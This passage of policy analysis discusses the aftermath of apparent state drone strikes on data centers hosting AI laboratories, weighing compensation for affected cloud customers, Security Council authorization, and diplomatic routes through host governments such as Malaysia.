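Compensation is the easiest of these measures to provide, and users may have no other source of it. Two days after the first strike on its data centers, Yandex changed its terms of service to exclude liability for failures caused by drone attacks. Amazon promised to replace damaged equipment, but it can't restore customers' lost data. If the attack in Malaysia cost 200,000 foreign customers $500 each, compensating all of them would cost $100 million, far less than a large data center. A government that said it had saved humanity would look very bad if it refused. But it can't pay without admitting what it did, so victims can be compensated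 only if the attacker acknowledges the attack.

Authorization from the Security Council would probably change more minds than anything else, because governments could then support the attack without accepting that any state may launch one on its own judgment. The vote on the Gulf shows that the Council can act within days when no permanent member objects, but China would almost certainly object to an attack on a Chinese laboratory.

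When a Chinese project is in a third country such as Malaysia, the United States could take its evidence to the host government. Malaysia has authority over the laboratory and could order it to stop or have the power company disconnect it. China might be furious, but there would have been no attack. If Malaysia reviewed the evidence and refused to act, other governments would want to know why before they accepted that an attack was necessary.
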